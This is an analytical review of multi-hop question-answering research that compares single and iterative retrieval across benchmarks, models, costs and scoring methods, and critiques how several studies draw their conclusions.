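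*ReAct* describes the agent's context as a growing record of thoughts, actions and observations, which can become too long for a model that accepts only a limited amount of text. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) therefore lets the agent summarize as well as search and answer. Each search adds its results to the record, and the agent can replace the whole record with a shorter summary. It then cannot use anything the summary leaves out, such as the name of a bridge entity, in its next query.

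*Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added search to QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. When the model writes a query between two special markers, the system pauses the model and runs a web search. A separate call to the same model condenses the documents, using the query and the reasoning so far. The system then inserts the condensed text into the reasoning, and the model continues.

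| QwQ-32B, exact match | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| No documents | 25.4% | 23.0% |
| One search with the question | 34.2% | 29.6% |
| Agent without the condensing step | 43.0% | 33.6% |
| Search-o1 | 45.2% | 34.0% |

The agent's advantage over one search was about twice as large on HotpotQA as on Natural Questions, as expected if the benefit comes largely from finding a second article. Condensing the documents added only about 2 points on HotpotQA. Long reasoning wasn't essential either, since the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B model improved from 38.6% to 44.6% when it worked as an agent.

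Comparisons across papers are much less reliable than comparisons within one paper. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B had an F1 of 34.7 without any documents in Li and colleagues' experiment, and 31.3 with one search in Ammann and colleagues' experiment. Searching is unlikely to have made the model worse in general. The two teams used different prompts, sources and samples of questions, and these differences can easily affect F1 more than the search method does.

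### How an error passes to the next search

In a loop, one step's output is the next step's input. If the first search misses the bridge article, the system writes its second query from irrelevant text. If it finds the article but picks the wrong name, the second search may work perfectly and return accurate information about the wrong thing. The probability of finding both paragraphs in this way is

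$$P(\text{first found})\times P(\text{second found}\mid\text{first found})$$

When GoldEn Retriever's two queries were tested separately, the first found the intended paragraph for 85.9% of questions and the second for 64.8%. Multiplying these gives an expected rate of 55.7% for finding both. The complete system reached 61.0%, and Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to single queries that happened to find both paragraphs. Longer chains fail more often. If every step succeeds 85% of the time, a two-step chain succeeds 72% of the time and a four-step chain 52%.

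Training can make a system less prepared for such errors. When a search missed the gold paragraph during GoldEn Retriever's training, Qi and colleagues inserted it into the results. The network that writes the second query was therefore always trained on text that included the right paragraph, which may be missing in actual use. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) instead trains an embedding model on the situations that its own searches produce. On HotpotQA-Long, a set of 300 questions that need three to five hops, the trained retriever found all the evidence within ten passages for 29.6% of questions, compared with 1.0% for a single dense search. On MuSiQue the figures were 59.8% and 27.1%. The two methods differ in both training and number of searches, so the training accounts for only part of the improvement.

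Language models can also introduce errors by writing something false and then searching for it. One HotpotQA question asks which 1935 MGM musical also starred the tap-dancing soloist of *My Feet Keep Dancing*. Without documents, GPT-3 identified the dancer as Eleanor Powell and then named one of her musicals. With IRCoT, it correctly identified Fayard Nicholas and then found *An All-Colored Vaudeville Show*. If it had written Powell's name in IRCoT's first sentence, the next search would have returned text about Powell, which might not have exposed the mistake. More often, retrieving after each sentence seems to prevent errors. Trivedi and colleagues checked GPT-3's reasoning on 40 HotpotQA questions and found that half as many chains contained a false statement with IRCoT as with one search.

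Yao and colleagues read 50 of ReAct's failed runs on HotpotQA. They attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. In another 23%, a search returned nothing useful, and the model had trouble recovering. In most of the rest, the answer was right but didn't match the reference wording. None of the failures came from invented facts, which caused 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without searching.

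### Deciding when to stop

GoldEn Retriever and Xiong and colleagues' system avoid this decision by always searching twice. This is sensible for HotpotQA, where every question has two gold paragraphs, but a system wouldn't generally know in advance how many searches a question needs. A question from Natural Questions usually needs one search, and a MuSiQue question may need four.

A system that stops too early has to answer without the second article. It can guess, rely on memory or take a plausible answer from the article it has. This often works on HotpotQA because so many of the questions have shortcuts, so stopping early lowers scores less than it should. The drop is larger on questions whose last fact is obscure.

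Stopping too late wastes time and adds irrelevant text, which can lead the reader to a wrong answer. In Li and colleagues' experiment, QwQ-32B correctly answered 65.6% of the questions in TriviaQA, a collection of mostly single-hop trivia, with one search, compared with 62.0% as an agent and 63.4% with Search-o1. Searching more also has diminishing returns on HotpotQA. Fewer than 1% of ReAct's correct runs used all seven steps, so ReAct's researchers saw no reason to allow more.

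IRCoT stops searching as soon as the model writes that it has an answer, a simple rule that relies on the model's judgment. Other systems learn when to stop. A survey, *Retrieving and Reading* (2021), describes a retriever that can select an end-of-evidence marker instead of another passage. *S2G-RAG* (2026) uses a separate judge, which decides after each search whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, describes what is missing. That description can then guide the next query. To train the judge, the developers ran the search loop to a fixed limit, saved the evidence after every round and had a stronger model label each stage.

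### Replacing repeated calls to a language model

Calling a language model several times for each question is slow. *EfficientRAG* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead chooses queries with two much smaller networks, each with 304 million parameters. Like GoldEn Retriever, these networks select words from the text they are given rather than writing freely.

One example is the question "How large is the shopping mall where KGOT radio station has its studios?" After the first search, a network called the labeler reads the question with each retrieved passage. It marks the useful words, here "KGOT" and "in the Dimond Center", and decides whether the passage is worth keeping. A second network, the filter, reads the question and the marked words and keeps only what the next query needs, which gives "How large is Dimond Center?" If the labeler rejects a passage, the system doesn't search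 further from it. The loop ends when the labeler has rejected everything or the system reaches a limit. A language model reads the passages and answers only after the loop ends.

The researchers compared this with two methods that call the language model repeatedly. In Self-Ask, the model asks and answers one follow-up question at a time. In Iter-RetGen, the system adds the model's previous answer to the question and searches again. All four methods used Llama-3-8B, the larger model in this experiment, which this report still counts as small. The times come from 200 MuSiQue questions.

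| Method | HotpotQA recall | Passages retrieved | HotpotQA EM | Language-model calls | Seconds per question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One search | 70.5% | 10.0 | 38.2% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Self-Ask | 73.4% | 35.3 | 33.6% | 7.2 | 27.5 |
| Iter-RetGen, three rounds | 83.1% | 16.4 | 56.8% | 3.0 | 9.7 |
| EfficientRAG | 81.8% | 6.4 | 50.6% | 1.0 | 3.6 |

EfficientRAG was almost as fast as a single search and scored 12 points higher. Its exact match score was lower than Iter-RetGen's, but it had nearly the same recall with fewer than half as many passages. Self-Ask scored lower than a single search despite its higher recall, so searching several times doesn't automatically help a small model. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the model had to produce partial answers from noisy text and often failed.

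Iter-RetGen's results also show that a third round can add little. Exact match rose from 55.5% with two rounds to 56.8% with three, but accuracy as judged by GPT-3.5 fell from 59.3% to 57.6%.

These savings require training. A model with 70 billion parameters generated about 357,000 examples for the labeler and 73,000 for the filter from HotpotQA alone. Networks trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA reached 43.4% exact match on HotpotQA, which was lower than with HotpotQA training but still above a single search. EfficientRAG was less successful at finding evidence on MuSiQue, with a recall of 49.5%, slightly below that of a single search. It also retrieved fewer passages there, about six instead of ten, and MuSiQue questions can need more hops than HotpotQA questions.

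### Combining a plan with a loop in 2026

*STRIDE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) returned to planning but filled in the names during the search. A language model first writes an abstract plan that mentions only types of things. For a question about who wrote the book behind the film *Lincoln*, the plan goes from a film to its source book to the book's author. This is meant to keep the system from treating "Lincoln" as the president and searching through the many books about him. The model then turns the plan into specific sub-questions.

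A component called the supervisor tracks which sub-questions the system has answered. It runs independent sub-questions in parallel, such as those in a comparison question, and holds back any that depend on an earlier result. In the Mick Carter example, it would wait for the pub's name before searching for the address. The supervisor rewords the query if a search finds nothing useful, and skips the search if the collected facts are already enough. The system uses separate prompts to extract facts from the retrieved passages and to answer each sub-question. If the process fails or reaches five rounds, the system uses a fallback prompt to answer from whatever it has found.

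| Qwen3-8B, exact match | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---:|---:|
| No documents | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| One search | 50.1% | 14.4% |
| DualRAG, another iterative system | 55.2% | 22.9% |
| STRIDE | 54.9% | 28.8% |
| STRIDE with trained components | 60.1% | 35.0% |

Without training, STRIDE scored about 5 points higher than one search on HotpotQA and 14 points higher on MuSiQue. The gain was probably larger on MuSiQue because its questions have fewer shortcuts and some need more than two hops. STRIDE and DualRAG were nearly tied on HotpotQA, but STRIDE used about half as many tokens (the word pieces a model processes) and took 4.4 seconds per question instead of 11.1. On HotpotQA, removing the abstract plan lowered STRIDE's exact match to 51.0%, and replacing the supervisor with a fixed sequence of steps lowered it to 52.2%.

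Rewording failed queries was less successful. When untrained STRIDE reworded a query for a HotpotQA question, its final answer scored above zero F1 on only 30% of those questions. Training raised this to 63%. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model can apparently follow the instruction to try another query but often doesn't find one that works.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by cause. They first had a stronger model check the plan. If the plan was sound, they checked whether the system had retrieved all the gold documents, and if it had, they counted the failure as an error in execution. Of 414 failures on HotpotQA, 90 came from the plan, 127 from retrieval and 197 from execution. On MuSiQue, planning and retrieval together caused 524 of 642 failures. The collections contained only the gold and distractor paragraphs for each benchmark, so retrieval would probably cause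 a larger share of the failures if the system searched all of Wikipedia. But in almost half of the HotpotQA failures, the system had made a sound plan and found both articles, so further searches would have done little to help.

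## One search against several with the same model

As Chen and colleagues' failures show, a system can find both articles and still answer wrongly, so more searching doesn't guarantee more right answers. A comparison of one search with several measures two things at once: how often the system collects all the evidence, and how often the model answers correctly from what it has. If $E$ stands for complete evidence, accuracy breaks down as

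$$P(\text{correct}) = P(E)\,P(\text{correct}\mid E) + P(\text{not }E)\,P(\text{correct}\mid\text{not }E)$$

The second product can be large on HotpotQA, because a model can often remember the answer, guess it or take a shortcut. Additional searches should raise $P(E)$, but they may also lower both conditional probabilities. The model has more irrelevant text to read, and it has to write queries in a set format and decide when to answer. These invented figures show how the effects can combine:

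| Invented example | One search | Several searches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions with complete evidence | 50% | 65% |
| Correct answers when evidence is complete | 70% | 55% |
| Correct answers when evidence is incomplete | 20% | 15% |
| Correct answers overall | 45% | 41% |

Searching several times instead of once finds complete evidence for 15% more of the questions but lowers accuracy by 4 points. To match the accuracy of a single search, it would have to find complete evidence for 75% of the questions. Something similar seems to have happened in Zhuang and colleagues' experiment, where Self-Ask had higher recall than a single search but lower exact match.

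Accuracy with complete evidence may fall because the model reads worse, or because the questions for which only repeated searching finds the evidence are harder. Suppose one search finds complete evidence for 50% of the questions, and repeated searching finds it for another 15%. If the model gets 70% of the first group right and 40% of the second, its accuracy with complete evidence falls from 70% to 63%, although it does no worse on any question. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to compare results on the same questions.

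### Small models that did worse with repeated searches

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to use a search engine and compared them with versions without this training. Those versions show what small models do with a search loop when they have only a prompt to guide them. The loops were IRCoT, which uses sentences from the model's reasoning as search queries, and Search-o1, in which the model pauses its reasoning to search. Every method searched the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia with the E5 embedding model and received three passages per search.

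| Exact match, untrained models | HotpotQA, 3B | HotpotQA, 7B | Natural Questions, 3B | Natural Questions, 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No search, immediate answer | 14.9% | 18.3% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| No search, reasoning first | 2.1% | 9.2% | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| One search with the question | 25.5% | 29.9% | 34.8% | 34.9% |
| IRCoT | 16.4% | 13.3% | 11.1% | 22.4% |
| Search-o1 | 22.1% | 18.7% | 23.8% | 15.1% |

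On HotpotQA, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11 points lower with Search-o1 than with one search, and almost 17 points lower with IRCoT. Its IRCoT score was below the 18.3% it reached with no documents. Bad search results alone can't easily explain that, because a model that ignored them would still have scored about 18%.

One search is usually enough for Natural Questions, yet in three of the four comparisons there, the loop lost more than it did on HotpotQA, where questions need two articles. If the models' main weakness were picking out the bridge entity and searching for it, the losses should have been concentrated on HotpotQA. Using the loop at all seems to have hurt performance.

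### Failed formats and long answers

The second row of the table suggests that much of the drop in accuracy came from having the model reason before it answers. The models in that row didn't search, but reasoning first halved the 7-billion-parameter model's HotpotQA score and cut the 3-billion-parameter model's TriviaQA accuracy from 28.8% to 3.2%. The smaller model probably often failed to mark its final answer in the required way or answered in a full sentence, which exact match rejects, since reasoning first is unlikely to have erased almost 90% of its trivia knowledge. IRCoT and Search-o1 also have the model reason before it answers, so they probably had the same problems.

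In *s3*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) largely removed this difficulty. They used the same 7-billion-parameter model, corpus and embedding model, again with three passages per search, and allowed IRCoT up to four rounds. But they discarded IRCoT's own answer and gave the passages it had collected to a separate copy of the model, which answered with the same prompt as in the single-search condition. They also scored answers more leniently, counting an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or if another language model, Claude 3 Haiku, judged that it did.

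*ReSearch* (2025) tested the same 7-billion-parameter model with IRCoT's own answers. It used five passages per search and scored each answer both by exact match and with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table compares the three experiments.

| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | One search | IRCoT | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jin and colleagues, exact match | 29.9% | 13.3% | −16.6 |
| *ReSearch*, exact match | 31.9% | 30.3% | −1.6 |
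| *ReSearch*, model as judge | 49.6% | 52.1% | +2.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues, exact match | 13.6% | 15.4% | +1.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues, lenient scoring | 46.6% | 50.9% | +4.3 |

In *ReSearch*, IRCoT did slightly worse than one search by exact match and slightly better according to the judge. The two measures would differ in this way if IRCoT's answers tended to be longer. Iter-RetGen, which also searches repeatedly, beat one search by about 2.5 points on both measures in the same experiment.

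The two exact match scores for IRCoT, 13.3% and 30.3%, are 17 points apart, while the corresponding single-search scores differ by only 2. Two more passages per search are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Most of the loss in Jin and colleagues' experiment therefore probably came from how they prompted IRCoT or extracted its answers. That loss isn't good evidence that a model of this size can't handle repeated searching.

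With a single search, Jiang and colleagues scored 13.6% on HotpotQA by exact match, while Jin and colleagues scored 29.9% with the same model, corpus, embedding model and number of passages. On Natural Questions the scores were 5.8% and 34.9%. The most likely cause is the prompt for the final answer, so its wording can matter more than the choice between one search and several. Three students graded 1,000 answers from Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Of the answers they considered correct, only 15.8% were correct by exact match, compared with 96.4% by the lenient score.

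Lenient scoring can accept wrong answers. An answer that names several candidates can pass because one of them is right, and "not true" can pass for "true" because it contains the word. This matters less here because the same prompt produced the answers in both conditions.

The passages that the 7-billion-parameter model collected with IRCoT also helped other models answer questions. Compared with one search, they raised the lenient HotpotQA score by 3.3 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and by 4.1 points for Claude 3 Haiku. On Natural Questions, all three models gained between 0.6 and 1.5 points. An untrained small model can evidently write follow-up queries that find useful evidence, and the benefit is larger when questions need two articles.

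### Prompts written for larger models

Another possible explanation is that the loops were too demanding for models this small. Li and colleagues measured their 11-point gain from Search-o1 on HotpotQA with QwQ-32B, a much larger model. Jin and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. On HotpotQA, Search-o1 scored 11.2 points lower than one search with the 7-billion-parameter model but only 1.1 points lower with the 14-billion-parameter model. On Natural Questions, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2 points higher with Search-o1 than with one search. But with the 3-billion-parameter model, which should have had the most trouble following the prompt, Search-o1 scored only 3.4 points lower than one search on HotpotQA.

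The explanation works less well for IRCoT. In *ReSearch*, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 8 points lower by exact match with IRCoT than with one search, and the judge rated the two methods about equal. IRCoT did better relative to one search with the 7-billion-parameter model. Trivedi and colleagues also found that IRCoT improved the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model, although that model was older and they gave it worked examples to follow.

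Search-o1's low scores don't show that its searches were poor, either. Jiang and colleagues had Claude 3 Haiku answer from passages that a 14-billion-parameter model had collected with Search-o1. Haiku scored 58.1% on HotpotQA with these passages and 50.7% with passages from a single search. On Natural Questions, the two scores were within a point of each other. Jiang and colleagues didn't repeat the test with a smaller model searching, so Search-o1's queries might get worse below 14 billion parameters.

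On harder questions, the loops did relatively well even in Jin and colleagues' experiment. At 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, both loops equaled or beat one search on MuSiQue and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-hop questions written so that an ordinary web search would fail to answer them. On Bamboogle, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 32.0% with Search-o1 and 8.0% with one search. The searches don't account for all of the loops' accuracy, because the 14-billion-parameter model scored 43.2% on Bamboogle by reasoning without any documents, compared with 41.6% with Search-o1 and 31.2% with IRCoT.

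### Giving one agent a larger search budget

*Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (McCleary and Ghawaly, 2026) gave the same search agent different budgets, so the method stayed the same. The agent tells the model how many searches and tokens it has left. After the last search, the system removes the search tool, and the model has to answer from what it has. Each search combines word matching with embeddings and returns five passages. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and the researchers agreed with 198 of the 200 HotpotQA judgments they checked by hand.

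The comparison covered six models, the smallest of which was Llama 3.1 8B, with between 467 and 537 questions per benchmark. TriviaQA is a useful control because most of its questions ask for a single fact.

| Accuracy by maximum number of searches | 1 | 2 | 3 | Unlimited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 49.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 56.2% | 62.1% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
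| Qwen3 14B, HotpotQA | 48.2% | 68.3% | 69.4% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3 14B, TriviaQA | 46.5% | 50.1% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, HotpotQA | 66.4% | 74.3% | 78.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, TriviaQA | 85.7% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 86.4% |

With three searches instead of one, Llama's accuracy rose by 13.7 points on HotpotQA and 12.6 on TriviaQA. These gains equal 27% and 29% of its errors with one search. Few TriviaQA questions need a second article, so the similar gains suggest that repeated searching helped mainly in some other way than by finding one.

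The most likely reason is that additional searches let the agent recover from a bad first query. Unlike in direct retrieval, the model writes the first query here, and it cannot correct that query if it is allowed only one search. IRCoT always searches with the question first, so it has less to correct, and in Jiang and colleagues' experiment it gained only 1.1 points on TriviaQA. They also found that the question is a good first query. When they stopped a trained searcher from starting with it, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 62.4% to 57.0%.

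The 1-point difference between the HotpotQA and TriviaQA gains doesn't measure the value of finding the second article, because the benchmarks have different document collections and the models remember different shares of the answers. The way the gains were divided between searches also suggests that bridge articles played some part. Llama made over four-fifths of its HotpotQA gain with the second search, whereas its TriviaQA gain was split about evenly between the second and third. The pattern is clearer for Qwen3 14B, which gained 20 points from a second search on HotpotQA and 1 from a third. GPT-4.1-mini gained almost 12 points on HotpotQA from two additional searches and nothing on TriviaQA, probably because it could already answer most of the trivia.

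A second search did not raise Llama's accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA, even though the questions in that dataset also draw on pairs of articles. Llama scored 20.2% with one search, 19.4% with two and 25.4% with three. With samples of around 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the smaller differences between search budgets may be due to chance.

### Why the two experiments disagree

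Jin and colleagues found that loops lowered accuracy, while McCleary and Ghawaly found that additional searches raised it. These results are compatible because the two studies used different single-search baselines. Jin and colleagues' baseline was direct retrieval, in which the model only had to read three passages and answer. Replacing it with a loop added searches, but also the work of running the loop and any formatting mistakes. McCleary and Ghawaly's model ran a loop even when limited to one search, so any accuracy lost to running the loop lowered the scores at every search budget and largely canceled out of the comparison.

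A small model could therefore lose 15 points when it switches from direct retrieval to an agent with one search, then gain 12 from two more searches and still score 3 points below direct retrieval. It could also lose only 3 points at the switch and gain the same 12, which would put it 9 points above. An experiment would have to test direct retrieval, the agent with one search and the agent with several, all with the same scoring, to tell these cases apart. McCleary and Ghawaly list the lack of a direct-retrieval baseline among their study's limitations and don't claim that their agent would beat one.

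Other differences in their experiment favored the loop. Their judge accepted long answers that exact match would have rejected. Their agent searched only the documents supplied with each benchmark, which should make the right article easier to find than in a copy of Wikipedia. It could also write up to 16,000 tokens. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA was 33.4% with unlimited searches but only 4,000 tokens, lower than with one search and all 16,000 tokens. McCleary and Ghawaly suspect that HotpotQA requires more tokens for combining evidence. That doesn't fully explain the result, because Llama's score was about the same with 500 tokens as with 4,000, then almost doubled at 16,000.

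### Unequal numbers of passages

Searching more often usually gives the model more to read. McCleary and Ghawaly's agent could collect 15 passages with three searches, compared with five from one search. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, IRCoT could collect up to 12, compared with three for direct retrieval. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra passages rather than the new queries. A fair control would be a single search that returns 15 passages in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

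The number of passages retrieved could make a considerable difference. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, a single dense search found both gold paragraphs about twice as often with 20 passages as with two. Their two-search system, also limited to 20 passages, still did much better. Repeated searching also did better when Qi and colleagues and Trivedi and colleagues set equal limits for both methods. It therefore has an advantage on HotpotQA even with equal passage budgets, but an experiment that gives one method three or four times as much text can't measure the size of that advantage.

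The extra passages can also hurt the loop's accuracy. They make complete evidence more likely, but they also contain more wrong names and dates that a small model might pick. A loop could score lower than a single search because it passes everything it found to the reader, when its best five passages would have been enough. Equalizing the passages doesn't equalize the computation, because the loop also uses tokens for reasoning and queries.

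### A ten-point gain and where it came from

Shaikh (2026), in *Dissecting Agentic RAG*, tested each part of a more elaborate system on 5,000 HotpotQA questions, using Qwen2.5-7B throughout. The model splits the question into sub-questions, and the system searches for each in turn, up to five. For each one, it retrieves 20 candidate passages, and a reranker chooses the best five. After the last search, the model answers from all the collected passages. The model plans every query before the first search, so this isn't iterative retrieval in the sense used here.

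The full system scored 53.2% exact match, compared with 43.1% for a baseline that searched once. Shaikh concludes that most of the gain comes from running a short retrieval loop, but the other conditions in the same experiment don't support this.

| Condition | Exact match | F1 | Seconds per question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline: one search with the question, no reranking | 43.1% | 54.0 | 0.5 |
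| One search with the question, reranked | 51.9% | 60.1 | 2.5 |
| One search with the first sub-question only, reranked | 46.1% | 53.9 | 5.4 |
| Searches for the first two sub-questions | 52.9% | 61.3 | 5.6 |
| Full system, up to five searches | 53.2% | 61.6 | 5.6 |
| Full system with word matching and embeddings combined | 55.0% | 63.5 | 5.7 |

A single search with the original question reached 51.9% exact match once the system reranked the results. That is 8.8 points above the baseline, or 87% of the total gain, without any sub-questions or second search. Adding both raised exact match by only slightly more than one point. This difference is probably real, since Shaikh compared the two conditions on the same questions and got a p-value of 0.004.

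Shaikh's claim rests instead on the condition limited to one step, which scored 46.1%, 7.1 points below the full system. This is a weak control because it searches for only the first sub-question in the plan. For example, when asked whether LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members, the one-step system would look up LostAlone and never search for Guster. A search with the full question includes both names and might well find both bands. The lower score therefore shows that searching for only part of the plan works worse than searching for all of it, but not how much a second search adds to a good first search. Shaikh acknowledges that removing the sub-questions also reduces the system to one search, but still treats the one-step condition as the direct test of repeated searching.

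Reranking can't account for all of the 8.8 points either, since removing the reranker from the full system lowered exact match by only 1.7 points. The baseline also used a different search method and gave the model ten passages instead of five. The prompt or the length of the model's output probably differed too, because the response times of the baseline and the reranked single search are 2 seconds apart. Each calls the language model once, and the reranker adds almost no time in the full system. Exact match rose more than F1 between these two conditions, as it would if some of the improvement came from shorter or better-formatted answers.

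Shaikh also doesn't make clear whether each search covered only the ten paragraphs that HotpotQA supplies with a question. If it did, the baseline's ten results included every paragraph, and the other conditions could improve on it only by leaving out distractors or answering in a better form.

The best version of the system combined word matching with embeddings for every search. This added 1.8 points, more than the sub-questions and additional searches together. The obvious next test is a single combined search with the original question, followed by reranking. Shaikh didn't run this test, but the simpler system might well match the original full system in less than half the time per question. McCleary and Ghawaly similarly found that better ranking was the most useful addition to their agent on HotpotQA. Compared with word matching alone, combined search with reranking raised accuracy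 by 8.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 9.3 on average across the six models.

### The cost of searching again

Retrieval takes little time in these systems, and most of the delay comes from calls to the language model. In Shaikh's experiment, going from one step to five added only 0.2 seconds, because the model wrote all the sub-questions in a single call. That call took about 3 seconds, more than half the total. An agent that calls the model again after every search takes longer.

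Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, compared an agent with a fixed sequence that rewrites the query, searches once and reranks the results. The agent could reword its query and search any number of times. On average, it used 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.9 times as many output tokens as the fixed sequence, and took 1.5 times as long.

On finance questions and posts from an English-language forum, the agent searched again in only 10% of cases, and on average 53% of the documents it got back were the same as before. On a 100-point measure of how close to the top each method placed the relevant documents, the fixed sequence scored 49.5, a plain search with the original query 45.5, and the agent 43.9. These tasks rarely need a bridge entity, so the result has little bearing on HotpotQA's bridge questions. It is more relevant to the TriviaQA gains,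 because it suggests that when the first results are poor, reranking them can be a more efficient remedy than another search.

Running the loop was also harder for the smaller models. Ferrazzi and colleagues used a judge model to score answers from four Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. On the forum posts, the agent scored 36, 14, 6 and 3 points below the fixed sequence, in order of increasing model size. The finance questions showed no such trend, and the smallest model scored 7 points higher as an agent than with the fixed sequence.

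Running more searches can be cheaper than using a larger model. In McCleary and Ghawaly's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.4% on HotpotQA with three searches, while the much larger DeepSeek V3 scored 61.0% with one. DeepSeek V3 scored 80.5% with three searches.

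## Experiments that supply the evidence

Researchers can remove search from a question-answering test by giving the model oracle evidence, which means passages that are supposed to contain the information needed to answer. If the model still answers wrongly, better search probably wouldn't have helped with that question. The model may also answer correctly from memory, so these experiments need a score for the same questions without documents.

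Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, combines the scores in one ratio. Let $S_{\text{no}}$ be a model's score without documents, $S_{\text{oracle}}$ its score with oracle evidence and $S_c$ its score with some other set of passages, such as search results:

$$\frac{S_c-S_{\text{no}}}{S_{\text{oracle}}-S_{\text{no}}}$$

If a model scores 20% without documents, 60% with oracle evidence and 50% with search results, the search results provide 75% of the benefit of the oracle evidence. This share can exceed 100%, because annotators may leave out a neighboring sentence or an alternative name that would have helped the model. Xia therefore treats the oracle score as a reference point rather than a ceiling.

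Two studies from 2026 gave small models evidence in this way and reached opposite conclusions. Pandey concluded that models of up to 7 billion parameters mostly fail to use a passage even when it contains the answer. Liu, Sun and colleagues, in *Search, Do not Guess*, concluded that a model with 1.7 billion parameters is limited mainly by what it retrieves.

### One passage with the answer in it

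Pandey took 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA. Four models, with 360 million to 7 billion parameters, first answered without documents. Pandey counted a question as known to a model if the model's answer exactly matched the reference answer, and as unknown otherwise. The models then answered with passages from a dense search, and again with a passage containing the reference answer placed at the top of the list. The collection had such a passage for 756 of the 1,000 questions, and the table covers only those.

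| Exact match | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unknown questions, dense search | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown questions, answer passage supplied | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Known questions, dense search | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Known questions, answer passage supplied | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

The smallest model got nothing right once it had passages to read. The 7-billion-parameter model got only 14.6% of its unknown questions right with the answer in front of it, and it lost 41.6% of the answers it had previously got right. To find the net effect, Pandey weights each change by the share of questions it applies to:

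$$\Delta_{\text{net}} = p_{\text{unknown}}\,\Delta_{\text{unknown}} + p_{\text{known}}\,\Delta_{\text{known}}$$

The 7-billion-parameter model knew 18.5% of the questions. The supplied passages therefore changed its overall score by

$$0.815\times14.6-0.185\times41.6 = 11.9-7.7 = +4.2$$

points. For dense search, the same calculation gives $6.5-9.5=-3.0$ points, so ordinary search made the model slightly worse than no search.

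The separate scores for known and unknown questions look more dramatic than the net effect partly because of how Pandey formed the groups. Known questions start at 100% and unknown questions at 0%, so when a new prompt changes some of the answers, the known score can only fall and the unknown score can only rise. A lucky guess on a yes/no question also counts as known, though the model may guess differently under a new prompt. The net effect avoids this problem because it covers both groups.

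### Were the passages really evidence?

Pandey's collection held 500,000 passages, about 2% of English Wikipedia, chosen by a rule applied to article titles. If that rule was unrelated to the questions, the collection would include the original page for about 2% of the Natural Questions items and both gold articles for about 0.04% of the HotpotQA questions. Yet 75.6% of the questions had a passage containing the answer. Some of these passages may come from other articles that state the needed fact, but many must mention the same name, date or number in a different context.

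Pandey's search results also support this. The dense retriever's top 20 passages included one with the answer for 38.2% of the Natural Questions items and 30.6% of the HotpotQA questions, a total of 344 out of 1,000. (The paper gives a lower overall figure of 22.9%, which matches an average that also includes PopQA, a third question set on which every search failed.) So for at least 412 of the 756 questions with a supplied passage, that passage wasn't in the top 20. In such a small collection, a passage that answered the question should usually rank that high.

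Pandey acknowledges that some passages may mention the answer incidentally, and reports that leaving out the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed exact match by at most one point. Removing 15% could deal with a small minority of bad passages, but it can't fix the test if most passages fail to support the answer.

The errors can also be interpreted differently if the evidence was often missing. Pandey sorted 2,588 failures with automated rules and classed 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures as refusals. In one example, the 3-billion-parameter model was asked who wrote the music for *Phantom of the Opera* and replied that it couldn't tell from the context. Pandey counts this as a failure to extract "Andrew Lloyd Webber" from the passage. But if the passage mentioned Lloyd Webber without connecting him to *Phantom*, the model's reply was correct. In another 61% of the 7-billion-parameter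 model's failures, the answer had no meaningful overlap with the passage, which could also happen when a model ignores an irrelevant passage and guesses.

A passage that contains the answer to a HotpotQA question may still be only half the evidence needed. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model did better on its unknown HotpotQA questions (16.9%) than on its unknown Natural Questions ones (12.5%). Pandey suggests that HotpotQA's answers are more distinctive and therefore easier to spot. Another possible explanation is that some were yes/no questions, on which a model that first guessed wrong is likely to be right if it changes its answer.

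Strict scoring lowered the results further. One model answered that the Eiffel Tower was built between 1887 and 1889 and got no credit because the reference answer was "1889". Counting long and partial answers as correct would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. Strict scoring probably also explains some of the loss on known questions, since a model that answers briefly from memory may write a full sentence when it has a passage.

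Pandey also compressed the four models to four bits per parameter. As a check, Pandey ran Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits on 200 Natural Questions items, where it scored 24.0% without documents and between 16.5% and 17.5% with ordinary search. But Pandey never gave this model the supplied passages, so the check doesn't cover the main result. Compression at this level usually reduces a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy only a little, so it is probably a smaller problem than the passages.

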